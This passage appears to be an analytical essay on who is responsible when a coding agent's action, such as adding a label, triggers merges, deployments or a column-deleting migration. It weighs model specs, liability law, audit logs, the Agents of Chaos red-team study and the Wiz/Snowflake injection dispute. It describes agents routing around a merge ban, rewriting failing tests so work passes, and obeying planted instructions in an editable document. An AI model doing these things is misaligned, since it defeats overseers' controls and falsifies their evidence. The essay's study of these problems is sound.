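The search takes a moment and changes nothing. If the agent finds a workflow that merges labelled changes, it knows about the trigger and must ask for permission. If it finds nothing, it has done what anyone could reasonably expect, even if the bot turns out to run on a server elsewhere. An investigator can also check whether the agent ran the search, which is much easier than establishing what it believed.

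An agent may also wrongly conclude that it already has permission. It might reason that the ban on merging exists to prevent untested changes, so the ban no longer applies once its tests have passed. In Claude Code, if a user says "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks deployments until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent judges that the condition has been met. But the restriction exists only in the conversation, and shortening a long conversation to save space may remove it. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

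### What developers tell their models

AI companies also publish documents describing how their models should behave. A model can apply these only to effects it has information about, so in practice they work like versions of the knowledge rule. The documents differ on how much the route to an effect matters.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which the company uses in training, comes closest to addressing this question. Anthropic generally considers direct harms worse than facilitated harms that occur "via the free actions of a third party". Its example is a locksmith, who is more to blame for breaking into a house than for teaching a class to someone who then breaks into one. The weight given to a potential harm also depends on whether Claude is the proximate cause, as when it causes harm directly rather than helping a human who does harm, though Anthropic adds that being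 a distant cause is not good either.

A locksmith whose student breaks into a house is less to blame than one who breaks in himself, because the student made a decision that the locksmith did not control. A merge bot that checks for a label makes no decision, so it is not a third party in this sense. It is more like a machine that opens the door when the locksmith presses a button, and in that case we would say that the locksmith broke in. The constitution's examples do not cover automated systems, but the reason behind them suggests that Claude should treat harm through a trigger much like direct harm.

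The trigger owner is a free third party who earlier decided to build the bot. That decision seems to justify applying the discount only where the owner agreed to this kind of change, as in Case 2 but not in Case 4.

The constitution also gives a reason for caution, because Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own judgement than for what a user explicitly requested. The user asked for the removal of unused code and never mentioned the label, so adding it was the agent's own choice. Anthropic also tells Claude that it need not act as the last line of defence, because others have safeguards too, but that passage is about people who might misuse Claude's answers. It is less reassuring in a repository where the only other safeguard is a test that the agent can edit.

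However, the constitution concerns harm, and a forbidden merge may be harmless, so using the constitution in place of a permission rule would be a mistake. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the document describes.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, lists controlling side effects and staying within bounds among the ways to limit the damage from a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). In March 2026, OpenAI explained that a model working as an agent should fill in missing details itself while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". This wording seems to cover triggered actions without any need to ask about third parties, because a deployment triggered by adding a label is a side effect of adding it whether a person or a bot carries out the deployment.

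But an agent can control a side effect without asking permission for it. An agent that carefully checked every program for uses of the column, found none and then added the label could fairly claim to have controlled the effect, but it would still have caused a merge that the company had forbidden. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Spec a "north star" that OpenAI is still bringing its systems closer to, so the Spec too describes an aim rather than a guarantee.

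Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. The 37-page draft is intended for models from 2027 onwards (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*), and the company is still asking for comments (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). The provision that matters most here requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*).

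Microsoft's provision is the clearest instruction for Case 3. An agent that cannot merge, and would add the label only to get the merge another way, should leave the task unfinished. The agent still has to recognise a workaround, as it does under Claude Code's instruction not to route around a block, but Microsoft's wording makes clear that an unfinished task is an acceptable result. The provision does not help in Case 1, where the agent has no information that it is working around anything. Whether it applies in Case 2 depends on what the ban means, since using a bot as its owner intended is not obviously a workaround.

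### The design rule

The design rule does not depend on what the agent knew, how it interpreted its instructions or whether anyone has a complete list of triggers. If an agent's events cannot start other automation, a label it adds triggers nothing until a human releases it, even if nobody recognised the label as dangerous. GitHub already does part of this through its built-in token and the approval step for Copilot's workflows.

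A sensible rule would require permission only for triggered actions whose effects reach beyond the test environment, such as merges, deployments and messages to customers. If the rule covered every triggered action, it would also cover tests, and an agent would have to wait for a human each time it needed to check whether its code worked.

The system also has to recognise which events come from an agent. Amplifying notes that some agents work through the developer's own identity and leave no public sign of their involvement. A trigger that needs permission when an agent sets it off, but not when an employee does, would fire immediately for such an agent, as it would have for the sessions at Bashi AI that used the technical lead's account. A company that adopts the design rule therefore has to give its agents their own accounts.

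Delay is the main cost, and good measurements of it are scarce. Amplifying's figures at least show how long agents' pull requests take to merge:

| Agent | Share with a human reviewer | Median time to merge |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 87.5% | 4.3 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 78.3% | 43 minutes |
| Devin | 41.7% | 17 minutes |
| OpenAI Codex | 38.7% | 11 minutes |
| Jules | 37.5% | 1.19 hours |
| Claude Code | 33.3% | 25 minutes |

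The two agents with the most human review had median merge times of 43 minutes and 4.3 hours. Three of the other four had medians under half an hour, but the fourth, Jules, had a median of over an hour despite little human review. The table does not show how much time human approval adds, because people may also give different agents different work, and larger changes presumably get more review and take longer anyway. It does suggest that review need not take days, since most Copilot changes had a human reviewer and half merged within 43 minutes.

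Anthropic reports a related benefit from fewer interruptions. Among its business customers, people who use automated review produce about 25% more pull requests. This figure is a rough guide at best, because those people may already have been more enthusiastic users, and some of the extra pull requests may not be worth having.

The experiment with the testers raises a more serious objection. If people approve most dangerous commands, a release button may add a delay and very little safety. The best reply is that people seem to pay more attention when they can see a whole plan. Anthropic describes a mode in which Claude presents its full plan before starting, so the user can edit or approve it once instead of answering dozens of prompts. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual prompts. Many of the rejections are probably about taste or design, so the 39% doesn't measure how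 often users catch danger, but it does show that they don't approve plans automatically.

A release request could list the actions that will follow if it is approved. "Releasing this will merge the change, deploy it and permanently delete a column from the customer database" is hard to approve without thinking, whereas "Add label safe-update?" gives the reviewer almost no information. A program can produce most of the longer request from the company's list of triggers.

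### Where to put the human check

The company can apply different rules to different effects. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a summary of Anthropic's research on how people use its agent, reports that most of the agent's actions are low-risk and reversible, and only a tiny fraction have irreversible consequences. Likewise, in the running example, a later change can undo the merge and the pipeline can put the previous version back on the servers, but the deleted column is gone unless someone kept a copy.

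The most useful place for a human release is therefore just before the migration. If the agent labels 200 changes a year and ten of them contain migrations, a person reviews ten requests and the other 190 changes go out without waiting. The check would also apply to migrations that humans write. It would work in Case 1 because it depends on what the migration does, not on what the agent knew about the label.

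For the merge, the equality rule combined with an automated reviewer seems better. The company has already decided that agents may not merge, so an agent needs either the owner's advance agreement or a specific request from someone with authority before adding the label. The reviewer will miss some cases, but a mistaken merge is usually easy to reverse if the migration hasn't run. The boundary rule is good enough for test runs and internal notifications, where asking would be more trouble than the occasional mistake.

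Case 4 needs an extra safeguard, because the person releasing the migration would see a green check and might rely on it. By default, Claude Code's classifier blocks changes that weaken a test only if the test protects security, such as a check on who may log in, so it would not block a change that weakens a billing test. The company could add its own rule for tests that protect customer data, and the release request could list every test that the change edits. A reviewer who saw that a change deletes a billing column and rewrites a billing test would have good reason to open the change.

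Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves, even though automated review caught nearly everything that the testers caught. One reason is that someone has to decide whether the company will accept the remaining risk of losing data, and a classifier has no authority to do that. The person who releases the migration should therefore be someone who was allowed to delete the column directly, because otherwise neither the employee nor the agent would have permission.

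## Who answers for the harm afterwards

Suppose nobody stopped the migration. It deleted the column, billing failed, and customers want compensation. The agent cannot pay or be punished, so the candidates for responsibility are the user who assigned the task, the company that deployed the agent, the developer of the model, and the trigger owner.

In the running example, the user and both trigger owners work for the company that deployed the agent. Customers would normally sue that company, because employers generally answer for what their staff do in the course of their work. Deciding which employee was responsible then affects discipline more than compensation. If another firm runs the merge bot as a paid service, deciding who was responsible also affects compensation.

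### The case for each candidate

The user started the process and could have asked to see the agent's plan first. But "clear out the unused code" is an ordinary request, and someone who has never heard of the bot has no reason to expect it to affect the customer database. The case for blaming the user is much stronger if they knew what the label did and told the agent to hurry.

The deploying company chose the agent, gave it a token and decided that the repository needed no human review. It also benefits from the faster work and can buy insurance. Of the parties that could be held responsible, only the company has authority over both the agent's permissions and the triggers, which seems the best reason to make it pay outsiders first. Its best reply is that it bought the agent as a safe product and used it as instructed.

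That reply leads to the developer, which can correct a bad habit in every copy of the model at once. But a developer cannot know what each customer has attached to a label, so its responsibility looks weak in Case 1 (unaware). It looks stronger in Case 4 (faked condition), because weakening a test is a fault in the agent's own conduct, whatever the repository.

The trigger owner knew what the bot did and could have excluded migrations. But an owner who built the bot before the company had any agents made a reasonable choice at the time, and somebody else later changed who could add the label.

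To compare these claims, we can use two tests described by Mo, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents*. Each has a control condition and a knowledge condition. For responsibility based on intention, the party must have made a free and voluntary choice and actually known the relevant facts. For responsibility based on negligence, it must have caused the damage and been in a position to foresee and avoid it. Nobody passes the intention test in Case 1, since nobody knew that the column was in use and wanted it gone. The negligence test gives these results:

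| Party | Did it cause the loss? | Could it reasonably have foreseen the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| User | Yes, by assigning the task | Only if they knew that the label leads to a merge |
| Deploying company | Yes, by giving the agent access without requiring review | Yes, because it could have listed its triggers |
| Model developer | Yes, by supplying the model | In general terms, but not this bot or this column |
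| Trigger owners | Yes, by building the bot and the pipeline | Yes, if they knew that agents could add the label |

If "cause" means but-for cause, the control condition excludes nobody, and responsibility depends entirely on foresight. Telling trigger owners about agents' new permissions would therefore strengthen the case against them, because they could no longer say they had only human colleagues in mind.

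Mo and colleagues also describe recording beforehand who is responsible for a task, who is accountable for it, and whom to consult or inform. A company could do this for each trigger, so that someone has agreed to answer for the bot before anything goes wrong. This is fairer than using the log to choose someone to blame afterwards.

### What the law covers

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute does not create a new right to sue, and defendants can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' share of the fault.

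AB 316 does not distinguish between direct and triggered effects. Under it, the company in the running example could not defend itself by arguing that the agent had chosen the label on its own. The company could still argue that the loss was unforeseeable. That argument would be hard to make if the agent had deleted the column by its own command, because the agent had permission to delete columns. It is more plausible if the agent only added a label, though a lawyer could weaken it by asking why nobody had looked up what the label did.

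AB 316 defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A bot that only checks for a label hardly fits that definition, so its owner has probably not "used" AI by running it. The statute would then not apply to the owner, but the owner would be no better off, because the spring-gun cases had already established that owners cannot escape responsibility just because a device acted in their absence.

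The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts may presume a defect or a causal link in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

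The Directive would not help much with a billing failure. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they do not use professionally. The company could not claim for its column, and customers could not claim for purely financial losses. A customer might have a claim if the company stored family photographs and the migration destroyed them.

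For such a customer, the Directive comes closer than AB 316 to dealing with triggers. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including through interconnection. Merge bots and deployment pipelines are the kind of products people connect to a coding agent. A manufacturer also cannot reduce what it owes the injured person on the ground that someone else's act contributed to the damage, although it may be able to recover some of the money from that other party later. A developer therefore cannot defeat a claim just by pointing to the trigger's owner.

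The customer still has to show a defect. An agent may be as safe as people are entitled to expect if it adds a permitted label and has no information that the label triggers anything. It seems much less likely to meet that standard if it rewrites a failing test so that its change can merge.

Contract law has had rules for automated systems for longer. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means used to initiate an action or respond to electronic records without a person's review. Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or the terms.

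Suppose a coding agent corrects a stock figure to zero, and a purchasing program responds by ordering a thousand printers. A program can be an electronic agent whether it initiates an action or responds to records, so the purchasing program is one. A contract can form without any human decision, so the company probably owes the supplier for the printers. Section 14 does not address whether the correction counts as a purchase by the coding agent. The company needs to settle that question if it wants to decide whom to discipline, though the supplier does not need the answer.

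The model law's official commentary treats an electronic agent as a tool and holds whoever uses it responsible for the results. The drafters expected that AI might one day act autonomously, not just automatically, and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent. California's AB 316 has since ruled out autonomy as a defence in cases about harm, but not in contract disputes.

Visa's 2026 rules reportedly treat a payment by an AI agent as if the cardholder had started it. Such a rule would settle who is liable for the payment when an agent presses "buy". It would be harder to apply if an agent cancelled one subscription and a merchant's system responded by charging for another, because it would be unclear whether "an agent's payment" includes a charge that the agent triggered but did not make.

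### Placing responsibility on whoever reacts

The strongest argument against holding the agent's side responsible is about control. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) applies Promise Theory, which studies cooperation between independent agents. An agent here can be a person, an animal, a program or even a plan. The theory's basic rule is that no agent can make a promise on behalf of another. A sender can ask for something, but the receiver determines what happens next. For example, a catcher can drop a ball, although people tend to think the thrower decides whether it will be caught.

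Burgess calls this the downstream principle, because the power to choose lies with whoever receives a request or an offer. Under this principle, an AI agent's language model is responsible for answering a prompt, the agent software for acting on the answer, and the tools for allowing the access the agent requests. The agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent, and the end user has the final responsibility for having used the whole chain.

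In the running example, the agent's label is a request, which the bot accepts by merging the change. The trigger owner could have set the bot to check who added the label or what the change contained, and to refuse the request on that basis. On this view, the trigger owner should answer for the merge, and the pipeline's owner for the deployment.

The principle is right about prevention because a check in the bot works against every agent and every careless employee. The same reason favours the boundary rule. Applying the principle also means investigators don't have to work out what the agent believed.

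But a merge bot makes no choice when the label is added. Burgess partly anticipates this by allowing choices to be made by proxy. A lock accepts only the matching key because its maker built that choice into it, and the maker need not be present when the lock is used. Similarly, the bot carries out its owner's earlier decision about which changes to accept, so responsibility passes to the owner.

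Elsewhere, Burgess writes that agents without autonomy are "fully determined by their users". This gives a clear answer only if we know who the bot's user is. It could be the owner who installed the bot. It could also be the AI agent that triggered it, just as an employee who makes a copy is using the photocopier that an office manager bought. If the agent is the user, the downstream principle attributes the merge to the agent's side after all.

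The owner decided that the bot would merge labelled changes, and the agent decided to label this one, so neither fully determined what the bot did.

The principle also lacks a clear stopping point. After the bot accepted the label, the pipeline accepted the merge and the database accepted the migration. The database was furthest downstream, but nobody would hold it or its manufacturer responsible for executing a valid command. To get a sensible answer, we have to look for the last party that had both a real opportunity to refuse and enough information to see why it should. This test is based on knowledge and control, so the responsible party may be further upstream.

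Case 4 is harder still for the principle. The owner had arranged for the bot to refuse changes that fail their tests, and the agent made a failing change look like a passing one. Burgess is strict about a similar situation, in which a tool falsifies its results, and holds the agent that relied on the tool responsible for rejecting them. By that reasoning, the owner of the Victorian cigarette machine should have rejected the metal slug. Designers of coin slots would do well to follow that advice, but it doesn't excuse the person who used the slug.

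Burgess accepts that several parties can share the blame. Negligence in making or accepting a request can shift the balance, and Burgess expects complicated cases to usually end in a compromise between the parties. With those concessions, the principle is a useful reminder to include trigger owners when assigning blame, but it gives no good reason to leave out whoever set off the trigger.

### When agents set off other agents

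Triggers can also form a circle, so nobody is furthest downstream. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues deliberately created one in *Agents of Chaos* (2026). They ran AI agents on separate virtual machines, with email accounts, Discord chat, memory files and command-line access. Four of the agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks talking to the agents and trying to make them fail, and the paper describes eleven cases that went wrong or otherwise deserved attention.

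In one case, a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to act as relays, though the researcher owned neither of them. Whenever one agent posted a message, the other was to reply with its thoughts and a further question, so each message met the condition for the next. The exchange continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models process. The agents also designed a protocol for coordinating their work during the exchange, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely.

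If we assign responsibility to whoever reacted last, the responsible party changes with every message. It makes more sense to hold the researcher responsible for starting the loop, and to ask whether the owners should have let their agents take such orders from a stranger. The harm was small because 60,000 tokens cost very little, but the same loop could be expensive if it triggered deployments instead of chat messages.

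The experiment followed a scare in which an owner saw agents replying to one another, assumed they were in an infinite loop and shut one down. It later turned out that a person had been intervening every few messages to keep the conversation going, so the owner had attributed to the agents something a human was partly causing.

In another case, which had a longer chain of events, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document online, and added "holidays" with instructions for each. On one of them, Ash emailed Flux to try to get it to shut down. Ash also shared the document with a third agent, Jarvis, without being asked. Under the downstream principle, much of the responsibility would lie with the agents that acted on what they read and with their owners. Ash's owner should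 perhaps have prevented it from taking instructions from a document that outsiders could edit, but the researcher wrote those instructions to produce this behaviour.

In a test after the two weeks ended, a researcher impersonated Ash's owner and reported a made-up emergency involving a dangerous man. Ash emailed the accusation to its contacts, and several people wrote to the researcher about it within minutes. The researcher had also told Ash to get other agents to post about it on a social network, but Ash couldn't post there because of an unrelated suspension.

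Not all of the influence was harmful. One agent taught another how to download research papers, and the two worked out why the first instructions had failed on a differently configured machine. An agent also refused every attempt to make it broadcast hidden malicious instructions to other agents.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, and did not try to measure how often they do. Humans started most of the agents' actions, and the scheduled tasks meant to let agents act unprompted often failed to run. The study is therefore better evidence about people working through agents than about agents triggering one another without human prompting. The person at the start of each chain was also unusually easy to find, because the researchers had planned the tests and kept the conversations.

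### Measuring whether a record can identify anyone

A company with a missing column may have much less to go on. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, propose ways to measure whether a record is good enough to assign responsibility. For each action that matters to a company's policies, they define a responsibility chain, which starts with whatever carried out the action and runs back to the person or organisation that began the process. An investigator then finds how much of the chain can be recovered from the record, counting back from the executor and stopping at the first gap. Two measures follow:

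- Attribution completeness is the number of relevant actions with a fully recovered chain, divided by the number of relevant actions.
- Attribution chain depth is the average length of the recovered part, over all the relevant actions.

In the running example, the chain for the merge has three links: the merge bot, the AI agent and the user. If the log lists only the merge bot, only one of the three links is recoverable. For this merge alone, attribution completeness is then 0/1 = 0 and attribution chain depth is 1.

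We can also calculate both measures for the whole run, treating five actions as relevant. The table compares three possible logs. The first contains only the bot's merge. The second records what carried out each action. In the third, each of the agent's own entries also includes the name of the user who assigned the task, much as GitHub now credits a developer alongside Copilot.

| Action | Full chain | Links in full chain | Only the merge bot | Every executor | Executors plus the agent's user |
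|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Agent, user | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Label | Agent, user | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Merge | Bot, agent, user | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deployment | Pipeline, bot, agent, user | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Migration | Pipeline, bot, agent, user | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Attribution completeness** | | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| **Attribution chain depth** | | 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.4 |

Adding the user's name raises completeness from 0 to 0.4, but the whole improvement comes from the two direct actions, the push and the label. The three triggered actions are no easier to trace. A company that reported only the overall figure could appear to be making progress while still being unable to explain how the column disappeared. It should calculate completeness separately for triggered actions, where the result here is 0 out of 3.

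A perfect score would still leave out the trigger owners, because a chain allows only one predecessor at each step and the bot has two: the agent that set it off and the owner who set its trigger. When several parties jointly produce a result, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with a graph, in which an arrow connects two participants if one's output influenced what the other did. For the migration, arrows would run from the user to the agent, from the agent and the bot's owner to the bot, and from the bot and the pipeline's owner to the pipeline. The log that lists only the merge bot contains none of these five arrows.

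Nian and colleagues also prove that if checking a rule requires a certain field, and no relevant entry contains it, nobody can tell from the record whether anyone broke the rule. Suppose a company forbids its agents from causing merges, but its log does not record which event started each merge. The company could not enforce the rule even if it stored millions of other entries.

A company should also keep records of the actions it blocks, because those records may be the only way to tell Case 3 (detour) from Case 2 (intended). In one example, a policy check blocks an agent's attempt to send an email, a person approves a second version, and the agent sends it. A log with only the final email would not show the block or the approval.

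Recording an agent's own actions appears to take little time. Nian and colleagues describe a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record of it, which adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds. The record includes what carried out the action and in which session, but only part of the chain behind it. The team lists recording the full chain as an open problem. Members of the team built the tools that produced its evidence, and the team has not yet completed an audit of any deployed system.

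They also suggest building statistical signals into the text that agents generate, so that an investigator can work out which agent wrote which passage after the logs are gone. In tests with four to six agents, this method attributed between 82% and 87% of tokens correctly, although accuracy was much lower in a harder test that stripped out all identifying information. The method might help establish who wrote the migration, but it could not show who added the "safe-update" label, because the label is fixed text that looks the same whoever adds it.

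### The Snowflake dispute

A record can also lead people to blame the wrong party. Wiz (2026), a security company that Google owns, described on 17 August how its AI agent had broken into an internal system at Snowflake, a data company. Snowflake had a workflow in a public repository that ran whenever anybody opened an issue, and a flaw let text in the issue run as a command. Wiz's agent opened an issue, and the workflow sent the agent credentials for Snowflake's internal issue tracker.

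That was a triggered action, since Snowflake's own workflow released the credentials. Nobody seems to have doubted that Wiz's agent obtained them, and Wiz presented the break-in as its agent's achievement. Snowflake runs a programme that invites researchers to report such flaws, so the episode caused little trouble. Wiz reported the flaw on 23 June, five days after it went live, and Snowflake fixed it the same day.

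GitHub and Wiz disagreed about who had written the flaw. The commit that brought it into the main branch listed "Copilot Autofix powered by AI" as a co-author, and Wiz originally attributed the flaw to an AI-written commit. According to The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw*, reporters at The Hacker News then looked at the separate commits that had been combined into that one. Copilot's commit had changed a different file. The unsafe change was in a commit from August 2025, which GitHub attributes to a Snowflake engineer.

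The co-author line had remained after a squash merge, which combines all of a pull request's commits into one. The combined commit keeps every contributor's name but no longer shows who wrote which lines, so a reader who sees an AI tool's name beside a serious flaw can easily assume that the tool wrote the flawed code.

The Next Web reports GitHub as saying that a human wrote the contributions that led to the flaw and that Copilot Autofix neither contributed to nor reviewed them. Wiz corrected its post the same day. The new version describes Copilot as a co-author that checked the change and missed the problem, and adds that it is "unclear whether the code-change was AI-assisted". Ami Luttwak, Wiz's chief technology officer, went further in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw*, accepting that Copilot had not created the lines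 responsible. Luttwak said that looking at a pull request's co-authors "is not enough".

Wiz and GitHub still disagree about the review. The Next Web considers their accounts incompatible, but they may partly concern different products. Wiz reports that a GitHub Advanced Security scan examined the unsafe file without flagging it, whereas GitHub's reported denial concerns Copilot Autofix. If the two tools worked separately, the scanner could have missed the flaw without Autofix examining the file at all. That would not support Wiz's claim that Copilot checked the change, unless Wiz counts the scanner as part of Copilot.

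GitHub holds the logs that could settle the question, and its owner, Microsoft, competes with Google. A company that uses an outside supplier's merge bot could face a similar problem after losing a column, because the supplier would hold the best evidence and might have to pay for the loss. The company would do well to secure access to the supplier's logs in the contract.
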